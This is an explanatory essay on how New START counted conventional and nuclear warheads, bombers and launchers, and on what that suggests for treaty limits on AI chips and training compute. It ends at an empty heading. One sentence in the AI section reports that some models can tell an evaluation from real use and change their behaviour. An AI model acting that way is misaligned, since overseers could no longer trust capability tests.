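# New START's Counting of Conventional Warheads and the Design of Limits on AI Compute and Capability

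## What is a counting rule, and what would one count in AI?

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until February 2026. Such a treaty needs a numerical limit and a counting rule, which defines what counts as one unit toward that limit. Under New START's rule, a conventional (non-nuclear) warhead on a long-range ballistic missile counted the same as a nuclear one, but a bomber converted to conventional weapons did not count at all. People drafting agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can similarly choose to limit computer chips and computation for every purpose, or to exempt some purposes.

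### The forces and the three limits

The treaty covered missiles and aircraft of intercontinental reach, which the US State Department defined for the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and has a range above 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern edge of the continental United States and the north-western edge of Russia. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) serves the same purpose from the sea. A heavy bomber is an aeroplane that can fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling or that carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

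A launcher holds a missile and fires it. It can be a silo in the ground, a heavy vehicle or a tube in a submarine. The missile carries one or more reentry vehicles at its front, which survive the fall back through the atmosphere and deliver weapons to their targets. A missile is "deployed" when it is in an operational launcher. If a crew lifted it out for maintenance, the missile and launcher both became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to notify the other side.

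According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two presidents signed the treaty on 8 April 2010, and it was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026, including one five-year extension. From February 2018, it limited each country to 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and nuclear-capable heavy bombers (together, its deployed delivery vehicles), 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and nuclear-capable heavy bombers.

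Under Article III of the *New START Treaty*, a silo that holds a missile with three reentry vehicles adds one to the first total, three to the second and one to the third. Once the crew removes the missile, the silo adds nothing to the first two totals but still adds one to the third. A nuclear bomber at its home base adds one to each total, however many weapons it can carry. At a repair plant, it adds one to the third only.

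The negotiators began with two limits, on delivery vehicles and on warheads, and agreed to the third during the talks to restrain breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a force above the limit. A country with hundreds of empty silos and spare missiles could comply with the first two limits and fill the silos soon after, so the third had to include empty silos.

New START used "warhead", which ordinarily means an explosive device, as "a unit of account, not a physical item", in the State Department's words. The treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads covered the reentry vehicles on a country's deployed missiles plus one notional warhead for each deployed bomber. Non-nuclear items could take up part of that limit.

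### One air base, four totals

Kristensen (2010), an analyst of nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, gave the example of an air base with 22 nuclear-tasked B-52 bombers and perhaps hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles in storage. Under New START, the base counted as 22 warheads. The first START treaty, of 1991, assigned ten warheads to each US bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, so 22 such aircraft would have counted as 220. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no common counting rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the United States counted the weapons stored near its bombers, which would put this base in the hundreds, while Russia counted no bomber weapons because none were on the aircraft, which would put it at zero.

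The choice of counting rule could greatly change an arsenal's total without either government removing a weapon. Kristensen estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads in 2010, of which about 1,650 would count under New START's rule. For Russia, the two figures were 2,600 and 1,740.

Kristensen called the bomber count "fake". The State Department defended it by saying that neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day, so a literal count would have given zero. It also argued that bombers should count for less because they are too slow for a surprise first strike. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the rule either overcounts or undercounts, depending on whether one considers a weapon stored at an active bomber base to be deployed.

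The first official figures support this. In 2011 the United States declared 882 deployed delivery vehicles and 1,800 warheads. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, calculated that 144 of the vehicles must be bombers, which therefore accounted for 144 of the warheads. Only about 60 of these bombers had a nuclear mission. The others still had some piece of equipment that made them accountable. He estimated that the bases held up to 300 actual bomber weapons. The rule therefore counted more than 80 bombers with no nuclear mission and missed perhaps half of the actual weapons.

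For missiles, the change between treaties went the other way, towards a literal count. The 1991 text in the US Department of State's *START Treaty* attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. For a new type, that number was the most reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test. Suppose a country has ten missiles of a type it once tested with eight reentry vehicles, and it loads each with four. START's rule gives 80 warheads, while New START's gives the 40 actually loaded. The older rule overstated the force, but an observer could apply it by counting launchers. New START's count was more accurate, but it required inspectors to visit a base and look at the front of a missile.

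### Chips, operations and models

AI has hardware and units of measurement, but no unit to count that is as settled as a silo or a reentry vehicle. AI chips are processors suited to the arithmetic of machine learning. Developers use them for research, training and inference, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Training sets or changes a model's parameters, the many numbers that together determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

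The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an AI agreement could set its threshold in total FLOP, which measures the size of a job, or in FLOP per second, which measures the speed of the hardware. The two are easy to confuse. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

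Speeds are easier to grasp as a number of familiar chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that was the most widely used of its kind in 2023 and 2024. Its rated speed is 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. At that speed, one H100 would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 of them would take a little under twelve days. In practice, chips run below their rated speed, so training takes longer.

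Even this unit depends on a counting rule. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, because large laboratories now use it widely. Other analysts use 16-bit speed, or "total processing performance", which multiplies operations by the number of bits in each. Epoch AI finds that the choice seldom matters, since most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. But a chip with unusually fast 8-bit arithmetic would count for more under some measures than others.

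Counting each chip as one, whatever its power, would distort more. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU processors, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI reported that their combined computing power doubled over the same three months, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful. A quota on chips would have understated this growth. It would also reward packing more power into each chip, much as a limit on missiles alone rewards putting more warheads on each missile.

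### What an AI limit could count

An agreement could count hardware. Chips are physical objects with owners and locations, and a ceiling on capacity applies to idle chips as well as busy ones, just as New START's third limit applied to empty silos. It is less clear which chips to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The paper finds no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and its treaty measures a cluster's combined capacity instead of relying on manufacturers' labels for its parts.

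It could also count the computation that goes into each training run. A run is an event that leaves no object to list once it ends, so the definition must specify what belongs to it. Scher and colleagues include every process that optimises a model's parameters, from the first pass over a large body of data to later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They exclude methods such as prompting, which change a model's output without changing the model. A narrower definition would encourage developers to shift computation into whichever stage was exempt. To add up operations in different number formats, the draft uses the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so that switching to shorter numbers does not lower the count.

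Some laws already use thresholds of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both relied on developers' self-reported figures. New START also relied on each country's own declaration, but the other side could then choose a missile at random during an inspection and compare the declared number of reentry vehicles with the number it saw.

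The agreement could instead count what a model can do. A capability evaluation tests this, for example by checking whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Britain's AI Security Institute runs such tests before models reach the public, by agreement with the developers. Capability is the available quantity closest to the danger itself, and Scher and colleagues would have preferred it. They settled for computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Tests after training can also be unreliable, because some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

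### Neutral rules and the comparison

A payload-neutral rule counts weapons the same way whether their payload is nuclear or conventional. New START had such a rule for ballistic missiles but not for bombers, so its history provides evidence about both designs. The AI equivalent is a use-neutral limit, which counts chips or computation regardless of their use. A carve-out is an exemption from a limit for a named use or type.

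Counting rules can be more or less neutral. A ceiling on chips applies whatever the chips are used for. A ceiling on computation per training run applies whether the model is for medicine or missile design, but someone must still be able to tell training from inference. Distinguishability is the general term for how well an outside observer can tell a restricted item or use from a permitted one.

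The table pairs the main terms of the two fields. The pairings are hypotheses, and the right-hand column gives the condition each depends on.

| New START | AI counterpart (hypothesis) | Condition for the pairing to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | AI chip | Outsiders can find the hardware and agree on how to count it |
| Payload, nuclear or conventional | Use, restricted or permitted | Outsiders have comparable trouble telling one from the other |
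| Breakout, such as filling empty silos | Diversion of chips from permitted to prohibited work | The switch is quick and large enough to threaten the other side |

There are reasons to doubt that New START's approach would carry over to AI. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology that comes mostly from civilian industry and has many civilian uses. A hospital or a bank might rent AI chips, but nobody owns an ICBM launcher for civilian reasons. The quantities also differ. New START limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

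Lamberth and Scharre write mainly about military uses of AI, but their survey of past agreements bears on the choice between neutral rules and carve-outs. They find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, because enemies can coordinate more easily on simple rules. That favours a limit without exceptions. But they acknowledge that the treaties between Washington and Moscow, including New START, worked despite having complicated rules. They credit this to the fact that only two parties had to agree and that the rules governed what each built in peacetime, not how it fought. An AI agreement might also govern what countries build in peacetime, but agreement between two countries would be enough only as long as they controlled most of the world's chips.

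The second row of the table looks the weakest. A crew that changes a missile's payload has to open the missile and handle hardware, whereas an operator can move a chip from inference to training by loading different software. If that makes a chip's use harder to observe than a missile's payload, the case for ignoring use is stronger in AI. The drawback of ignoring it may also be greater, because so much of what AI chips do is harmless.

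Existing drafts parallel New START most closely in how they guard against diversion. Scher and colleagues cap both the total computation in a training run and the size of any cluster that operates without monitoring. The cluster cap limits operations per second, so a forbidden run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. New START's ceiling of 800 similarly restricted the equipment a country would need to break the other two limits.

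## How did New START count a conventional warhead?

New START counted conventional and nuclear warheads on missiles alike. Under Article III, the number of warheads on ICBMs and SLBMs was the number of reentry vehicles on deployed missiles, regardless of what those vehicles contained. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explicitly applies the count to every such vehicle, "including conventionally-armed reentry vehicles".

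### One reentry vehicle, one warhead

The result follows from two definitions. The treaty defined a reentry vehicle by its purpose, which was to deliver a weapon to a target or to test such a delivery. The weapon did not have to be nuclear, so a conventional explosive behind a suitable heat shield qualified. So did a test version full of instruments, if it was on a deployed missile.

The other definition, of "warhead" as a unit of account, made inspections easier. If the limit had applied only to a restricted kind of explosive device, someone would have had to establish which reentry vehicles held one. Under New START, countries declared their reentry vehicles, and inspectors could count them without knowing what was inside.

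Article II follows the same pattern, applying its ceiling of 1,550 to "warheads" on deployed ICBMs and SLBMs but to "nuclear warheads" on bombers. In May 2019 the Congressional Research Service wrote that conventional warheads on missiles would count under the treaty's "limit on nuclear warheads", which was slightly imprecise because the limit on missiles applied to reentry vehicles of any kind.

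New START counted reentry vehicles, whether conventional or nuclear, only when they were on deployed missiles. The Arms Control Association notes that the treaty, like START, did not track or limit warheads once they had been removed from missiles. A warhead in storage therefore counted as zero. Reentry vehicles on a missile in a test silo did not count either, because it was not a deployed missile, but the silo still counted as one toward the limit of 800.

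Article III also had an exemption based on a missile's purpose. A missile developed and tested solely to intercept objects away from the Earth's surface was not a ballistic missile under the treaty, so missile-defence interceptors did not count. Article V stopped either country from using this exemption to get around the limits. Neither could put interceptors in ICBM or SLBM launchers, or ICBMs or SLBMs in interceptor launchers. The ban did not apply to five silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that the United States had converted for interceptors before the signing, but the United States had to show Russia that those silos could no longer launch an ICBM.

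### Counting under a cover

Each country could make ten inspections a year at the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases, according to the US Department of Defense. A team of up to ten people flew to an agreed point of entry and only then named the base it wanted to see. Within an hour, the host had to freeze activity there, so it could not open silo doors, take missiles away or begin work to add or remove reentry vehicles. The host then declared how many reentry vehicles its missiles carried, and the team picked a missile to check.

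According to the State Department's analysis, if the missile was in a silo, inspectors could use a satellite receiver to compare the silo's coordinates with the declared ones and confirm that their escorts had taken them to the right place. They could keep the silo's upper edge in view from the moment the door opened. If the host moved the front section elsewhere for viewing, they could look inside the vehicle that carried it to make sure that no reentry vehicle was left behind. Each inspector then had up to fifteen minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away.

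During an inspection, the host could put hard, soft or combined covers over the reentry vehicles, provided that inspectors could still tell how many there were. Inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones. The covers concealed a weapon's design and could also conceal whether it was nuclear. This inspection was enough to check the count only because the treaty counted conventional warheads too.

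### The same missile under earlier treaties

Like New START, the 1991 START treaty did not distinguish between conventional and nuclear missiles, according to *Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. The two treaties differed in how they counted warheads.

START assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads, regardless of what a particular missile carried. The Arms Control Association calls this a type-attribution rule. Replacing eight nuclear warheads on one missile with a single conventional one would have lowered the total by seven under New START but left it unchanged under START.

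START made a similar presumption about launchers, most of which counted as if they held a missile until their owner eliminated them. When the United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, their 96 former ballistic-missile tubes still counted as deployed launchers, even though they could no longer hold a ballistic missile. New START dropped the presumption and let a country remove a launcher from the count by converting it.

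The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic nuclear warheads, compared with START's 6,000 attributed warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on New START, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction* (2010). The Moscow Treaty had no common counting rule, and its commission had no power to agree on verification measures, so the two governments relied on START's inspections and data.

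According to the committee's description, the Moscow limit would not have covered conventional warheads. The two treaties overlapped until START expired in December 2009. During the overlap, suppose a missile carried one conventional warhead but was of a type that START counted at eight warheads. It would have added eight to the START total and nothing to the Moscow total. Under New START, it would have added one.

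### Objects that did not count

A count of real objects also needs a rule for objects that are not weapons. A missile's front section can hold inert ballast and penetration aids, such as decoys that help warheads get past missile defences. Under the Eighth Agreed Statement in the treaty's protocol, non-nuclear objects in a front section did not count towards the 1,550 limit if the owner declared that the section also held at least one nuclear-armed reentry vehicle.

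This exemption did not extend to conventional weapons. The statement allowed nuclear-armed reentry vehicles to share a front section only with non-nuclear objects "other than reentry vehicles". It rested on what the State Department called a shared assumption that putting nuclear and conventional reentry vehicles on the same missile had no military utility. The department gave no argument for this, but one argument is that the reentry vehicles on a missile launch together, so a government could not launch the conventional ones without also launching the nuclear one.

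An inspection team's leader could ask to check every object the host had declared non-nuclear. The host then had to satisfy the inspectors that the objects were non-nuclear, and could choose to use a neutron detector to do so. Nuclear weapons commonly contain plutonium, which, unlike ordinary ballast, gives off neutrons.

The inspecting country normally supplied the detector, because using one supplied by the host needed a separate agreement. The host could examine the equipment beforehand, and even partly dismantle it, to make sure it could not collect other information. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in tamper-proof containers at the point of entry. Before an inspection, the team checked that the detector worked by taking readings with and without a small radioactive source next to it.

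At the base, the team first measured the natural background radiation at least 50 metres from any missile. A strong background could hide a weak source, so two readings had to average no more than 450 counts. If the average was higher, the team tried another spot. Otherwise, it used the average to calculate a comparison number for judging the object.

The host could take the object off the missile and put it at least 50 metres away, or leave it in place and shield it from neutrons from nearby reentry vehicles, as long as no shield stood between the object and the detector. Inspectors chose the point on the object to measure and took two readings from between seven centimetres and two metres away. If the average was no higher than the comparison number, they recorded the object as non-nuclear. If it was higher, they recorded that, and the governments could take the matter to the Bilateral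 Consultative Commission, which the treaty set up to resolve compliance questions.

A low reading was evidence that an object was not a nuclear weapon, but it did not rule out a conventional reentry vehicle, which would have passed just as a block of ballast would. A country could therefore have mounted three conventional reentry vehicles beside a nuclear one, declared them to be ballast and kept them out of the count. The main protection was the assumption that nobody would want such a missile, and a country that cheated this way would have gained only uncounted conventional weapons.

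The exemption did not apply to a missile with only conventional reentry vehicles, because its owner could not declare a nuclear reentry vehicle on it. Inspectors could not have used a neutron detector to distinguish a conventional warhead from a decoy, so they would have had to rely on the declaration and the shapes they could see.

### Working out the count

The table applies these rules to one missile at a time. A soft-site launcher is a fixed land-based launcher other than a silo, such as a launch pad.

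| Missile and launcher | Towards 700 deployed delivery vehicles | Towards 1,550 warheads | Towards 800 launchers and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational silo, four nuclear reentry vehicles | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Operational silo, four conventional reentry vehicles | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Operational silo, one nuclear reentry vehicle and three non-nuclear objects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test silo, four conventional reentry vehicles | 0 | 0 | 1 |
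| Soft-site launcher, four conventional reentry vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule is payload-neutral because changing all four reentry vehicles from nuclear to conventional leaves every total unchanged. The missile with one nuclear reentry vehicle and three other objects might look much the same under its covers, but it adds only one warhead. The all-conventional missile therefore uses four times as much of the warhead limit as the one carrying a nuclear weapon. That makes sense only if the limit is on the number of weapons a missile can deliver, regardless of how destructive they are.

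The last two rows mean that a country developing a conventional missile could fly it from a test range without using any of its allowance of 700 deployed delivery vehicles or 1,550 warheads. The missile and its warheads would count against those limits once the country put the missile into an operational silo or submarine.

### A deliberate choice

New START counted the reentry vehicles on each missile, whether or not they were nuclear. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee told senators that conventionally armed ICBMs and SLBMs would count towards all three of the treaty's limits, including the one on warheads. A country that wanted conventional missiles could therefore reduce their effect on the warhead total by loading fewer reentry vehicles on each, but it could not reduce their effect on the other two limits.

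Conventional missiles were on the negotiators' agenda before the two governments had settled the treaty's final limits. In July 2009, nine months before the signing, Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed on a list of points that the new treaty would cover. One point called for a provision on how ICBMs and SLBMs "in a non-nuclear configuration" affect strategic stability. BASIC, a think tank on nuclear policy, published the list in *Full text of Joint Understanding for START follow-on released* and read this point as a sign of difficulty between the two sides.

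In a single line of the treaty's preamble, the parties say they are "mindful of the impact of conventionally armed ICBMs and SLBMs on strategic stability". They do not describe the impact or say whether it is good or bad. The line is good evidence that both governments had considered these weapons, but not that they agreed on why the weapons mattered.

Other parts of the treaty support the same reading. The Eighth Agreed Statement refers to "nuclear-armed reentry vehicles", so the negotiators had a term for the narrower category and could have used it in Article III. Their rule for bombers did separate nuclear from conventional equipment. On the day of the signing, the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation publicly explained that conventional missiles would count as delivery vehicles and their conventional warheads as warheads. It added that the 1,550 limit left enough room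 for any such weapons the United States might deploy during the treaty's life.

### Did either country ever deploy one?

When New START was signed, there were no weapons of this kind to count. The Defense Department was studying "conventional prompt global strike", the ability to hit distant targets quickly without nuclear weapons. The Bureau listed three concepts, all still in development and demonstration: the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle, the Conventional Strike Missile and the Advanced Hypersonic Weapon. Some of this work concerned boost-glide weapons, to which the missile rule did not clearly apply.

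In May 2019, more than eight years after New START took effect, the Congressional Research Service still wrote only that the United States "may deploy a small number" of conventional warheads on ballistic missiles while the treaty lasted. No public record appears to show that either country deployed a conventionally armed ICBM or SLBM before the treaty expired in February 2026.

The official totals don't fully settle whether the missile rule ever counted a conventional warhead. The two governments exchanged warhead figures every six months, but the data categories in the State Department's analysis have one entry for warheads on deployed ICBMs and one for warheads on deployed SLBMs, and neither separates out conventional warheads. Four of them would have been impossible to pick out in a total of more than a thousand. Still, a new American or Russian weapon of this importance would probably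 have left traces in budgets, flight tests and official statements, so the rule most likely never counted one.

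## Why was the rule chosen, and what did it cost?

The United States had a detailed plan for conventionally armed ballistic missiles three years before the New START talks began. Russia wanted the treaty to ban such missiles and the United States wanted to keep the option, so the two governments agreed to allow them but count them toward the treaty's limits. The American plan would have used about 3 per cent of the delivery vehicles and 6 per cent of the warheads the treaty allowed. But Congress had already refused twice to pay for it, mainly because Russia might mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear attack.

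### An hour to anywhere

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021), the Defense Department set a goal in 2003 of being able to strike any target on Earth with a conventional weapon in as little as an hour, without relying on nearby forces. It called this mission prompt global strike.

The weapons were meant for targets that might soon disappear. In 2009 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed five examples, including a meeting of a terrorist group's leaders in a neutral country. A Tomahawk cruise missile can take two to three hours to arrive, even from a ship in the region. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, noted in *“New START” and Prompt Strike* (2010) that people often cited the example of the Tomahawks that failed to hit Osama bin Laden at a camp in Afghanistan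 in 1998.

Speed helps only if the attacker knows where the target is. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said in 2007 that a sudden strike would need "very convincing intelligence". The Congressional Research Service adds that a slower weapon already circling near the target would sometimes work better than a fast one fired from far away.

Officials also disagreed about how far these missiles could replace nuclear weapons. Some wanted to use conventional warheads instead of nuclear ones against some of the targets in the American war plan, a share that an industry analyst put at 10 to 30 per cent. General Kevin Chilton, a former head of US Strategic Command, objected that a conventional warhead would not be a weapon that "engenders fear" as a nuclear one does. Most supporters came to see the missiles as a "niche" capability for a few urgent targets.

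### Two missiles on each submarine

In March 2006 the Navy began speaking publicly about putting conventional warheads on some of its Trident II missiles. Twelve submarines would be available for patrol, with two more in overhaul. Each of the twelve would carry 22 nuclear missiles and two conventional ones with four warheads each. The total would be 24 conventional missiles and 96 conventional warheads, and the Congressional Research Service gives the same warhead total.

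Far fewer would have been ready for use at any moment. The Service expected only four submarines to be on station, two in the Atlantic and two in the Pacific, with eight conventional missiles between them. Probably only one or two of them would have been within range of the targets chosen for a conventional strike, leaving two to four missiles.

A conventional warhead has to land much closer to its target than a nuclear one does. Lockheed Martin worked on a reentry vehicle that would take GPS updates and steer with flaps as it fell, so that it might land within ten metres of a stationary target. The company flew versions of it on Trident missiles in 2002 and 2005. One proposed warhead would have scattered tungsten rods across an area of up to 3,000 square feet, slightly more than a tennis court, to disable an airfield or a building. Another might have destroyed a bunker if it could strike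 close enough.

The Navy first budgeted $503 million over five years. It later planned to have the whole force ready by the end of 2012.

### How a launch might look from Moscow

A Trident missile with conventional warheads looks like one with nuclear warheads, and it would have come from a submarine that carried both kinds. If the Navy had fired one at a target south of Russia, it might have appeared for many minutes to be heading for Russia. Russia's warning systems had deteriorated, and some reports suggested that they were even worse at monitoring launches from submarines than launches from land. Russian leaders would have had little time to decide whether to fire back with nuclear weapons.

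Congress had this worry before the Navy announced its plan. In 2004 it barred the Air Force from using research money to put an experimental gliding vehicle on any ICBM or SLBM. Congress said it might relax the ban if the United States agreed on safeguards with other countries.

Congress later gave the National Academy of Sciences $5 million to study the mission and recommend alternatives. The academy's 2008 report acknowledged the risk but concluded that it was not a sufficient reason to end the programme. The United States and Russia had tracked hundreds of missile launches and could collect enough data in flight to work out where a missile was going. On this view, Russia would not need to know what a missile carried as long as it could see that the missile would land outside Russia.

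Other proposals aimed to make conventional missiles easier to distinguish from nuclear ones. The Air Force suggested keeping its conventional missiles at bases such as Vandenberg in California, which housed no nuclear-armed missiles. The United States could also notify Russia before a launch or set up a dedicated hotline. The Congressional Research Service found weaknesses in these ideas. The missiles were meant for sudden crises, which would leave little time for calls. An inspection could show what a missile carried on one day, but not whether anyone had changed the warhead since. The Navy had fewer options because its submarines hide at sea and would have carried both kinds of missile.

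A counting rule does not solve this problem. It limits how many missiles a country has, whereas an officer tracking a missile needs to know what it carries. But both the fear of a mistaken launch and the difficulty of exempting conventional missiles from a treaty arise because outsiders cannot see the payload.

### From a ban to a count

The New START talks ran from April 2009 to March 2010. Russia initially sought to ban conventional warheads on strategic ballistic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the United States refused because a ban would have interfered with its plans for prompt strike. "We were firm during the negotiations," the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (*Senate Executive Report 111-6*).

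Edward Warner, who represented the Secretary of Defense at the talks, called the outcome a "permit-and-count regime". A senior Pentagon official testified in July 2010 that the United States had accepted this arrangement to protect its ability to develop and deploy prompt-strike weapons (Miller 2010).

The United States kept the right to deploy conventional missiles but had to count them under the same ceilings as its nuclear forces. Russia accepted a limit instead of a ban. The limit was loose, because the United States could legally have replaced the nuclear warheads on every missile it had with conventional ones.

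This history is based mostly on what officials said afterwards. Several senators asked for the full negotiating record, including drafts and notes, but the executive branch declined and instead gave them a classified summary of the talks on missile defence.

### Which reasons are on the record?

The best-documented reason is verification. Obama administration officials said they accepted the rule because it would be nearly impossible to distinguish a conventionally armed missile from a nuclear one. The committee gave a fuller argument in the U.S. Senate report. Any missile that can carry a conventional warhead over 5,500 kilometres can carry a nuclear one just as far, and satellite images cannot show what is under its nose cone. If conventional missiles did not count, a country could pass off nuclear missiles as conventional or keep conventional ones ready for a nuclear breakout.

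The fear of breakout appears in Russian accounts too. The PIR Center (2021), a Russian think tank, wrote that counting all warheads would have ruled out breakout with conventional ICBMs. Neither account includes an estimate of how long swapping the warheads would take. The accounts therefore document that people on both sides thought about swapping, but we are inferring that it would be quick.

That the governments wanted to avoid more intrusive inspections is also an inference. The committee's point about satellites applies only to observation from a distance. At a base, inspectors could have enforced an exemption for conventional warheads with the neutron detectors that the treaty already provided for. But each check would have covered only one missile on one day, and both governments may well have preferred a rule that did not need such checks.

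The talks on bombers offer some support for this. The PIR Center reports that the United States wanted to count the weapons actually assigned to bombers and verify them at storage sites, but Russia refused because of the technical and financial difficulties. This is evidence that Russia was reluctant to accept inspections of bomber weapons at storage sites, but it doesn't cover missiles.

Gottemoeller and Warner told the Senate that Russia also appeared to worry that US conventional missiles could become accurate and numerous enough to threaten a significant part of its deployed nuclear deterrent. They replied that the United States would buy only a small number of these missiles and would not acquire them for use against Russia.

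In *Strategic conventional arms deadlocks and solutions*, the Russian analyst Miasnikov (2023) defines strategic conventional weapons by this ability to attack nuclear forces. He lists New START's limits on conventional missiles and their warheads among the treaty's measures on such weapons. Ford also thought Russia wanted to restrain American conventional strength. The worry is well documented and fits Russia's opening demand for a ban, but no public record shows that Russia accepted counting because of it.

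If verification was the main obstacle, better detectors could allow a future treaty to exempt conventional missiles. But if Russia feared the conventional missiles themselves, it would want a limit on them even if it could identify every warhead.

### The argument in the Senate

In July 2010 Ford argued that the treaty created a "zero-sum trade-off". Because the limits applied regardless of what a missile carried, every long-range missile the United States assigned to conventional strike would have to come out of nuclear service. He expected the trade-off to last for years because he knew of no other way to carry out such strikes soon.

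Ford also saw a contradiction in the administration's aims. Obama officials said conventional prompt strike would help the United States rely less on nuclear weapons. That goal implied a fairly large force, because a missile fired at a terrorist camp would no longer be available to deter another country. Ford accepted that the limits "might not be too damaging" if the missiles were only for terrorists and hostile states' weapons sites, since very few might be enough.

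Five Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee (James Risch, Jim DeMint, John Barrasso, Roger Wicker and James Inhofe) wanted the Senate to attach an understanding or reservation that missiles carrying only conventional warheads would not count towards New START's limits. In their minority views in the Senate report, they dismissed the precedent of the 1991 START treaty because it was written before such weapons were practical. They also objected that New START restricted the most mature technology and left the country to rely on unproven ones.

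The committee's argument about disguise applied to their proposal, because Russia could have claimed the same exemption. The United States would then have had to trust Russia's word about what its uncounted missiles carried.

The administration mainly replied that it needed only a few conventional ballistic missiles. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote that the number would be "very small when measured against the overall levels" of strategic forces. Miller said that military considerations alone would limit the missiles to a niche role. The committee agreed that the treaty's limits left enough room for them, and added that they would be too expensive to use except against the most important urgent targets.

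This answers the complaint about a niche force but not Ford's point about replacing nuclear weapons, because a conventional force small enough to fit easily under the limits would be too small to replace many nuclear warheads.

The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than the two-thirds majority required. All five senators who wrote the minority views voted against it. The resolution of ratification, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), left the counting rule unchanged, but several of its passages dealt with conventional weapons.

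Condition 6 required the president to give two Senate committees a report before the treaty took effect. The report had to list every long-range conventional weapon under development, assess its costs and risks, and state whether the treaty's limits applied to it. It also had to describe measures that could help distinguish each weapon from a nuclear one. President Obama sent the report on 2 February 2011, three days before the treaty entered into force (Obama 2011, *Letter to Senate Leadership on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*).

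The same condition required the president to consult the Senate immediately if the president decided that the country needed more conventional warheads than the limits could accommodate alongside a robust nuclear force. Condition 7 required the president to certify, before giving Russia data from prompt-strike flight tests, that sharing the data served the national interest and would not make the weapon less effective.

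The resolution also recorded the American understanding that nothing in the treaty prohibited deploying long-range conventional weapons. Any such ban would need an amendment, and therefore the Senate's consent. The Senate also declared that conventional weapons "not co-located with nuclear-armed systems do not affect strategic stability" between the two countries. This declaration would not have covered the Trident plan, which put both kinds of missile on the same submarines.

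### The price in missiles and warheads

The table compares the Trident plan with the treaty's limits, which the Congressional Research Service gives as 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 1,550 warheads. The second row shows how much the Navy could have saved by loading each missile with a single warhead. The third shows how much of the force would have been available at any one time, although all 24 missiles would have counted under the treaty.

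| Force | Missiles | Share of 700 | Warheads | Share of 1,550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Trident plan | 24 | 3.4% | 96 | 6.2% |
| Same missiles with one warhead each | 24 | 3.4% | 24 | 1.5% |
| Missiles available at any one time | 8 | 1.1% | 32 | 2.1% |

The full plan would have left 676 delivery vehicles and 1,454 warheads for the nuclear force. This reduction would have mattered only if the United States wanted to use its whole allowance. The Navy meant to convert existing missiles, so the number of delivery vehicles would not have risen. If each missile had carried four nuclear warheads, the warhead total would also have stayed the same. The Navy could then have moved the displaced nuclear warheads to other missiles if there was room under the limit, but otherwise it would have had to leave them in storage.

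A conventional force meant to replace nuclear weapons would have used much more of the treaty's limits. As a rough illustration, replacing 10 to 30 per cent of 1,550 warheads one for one would take 155 to 465 conventional warheads, or 39 to 117 missiles carrying four each. The larger force would use 30 per cent of the warhead limit and about 17 per cent of the limit on delivery vehicles. If the substitution worked, the loss would matter less, because the United States would no longer need the nuclear warheads it gave up.

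### What stopped the conventional Trident?

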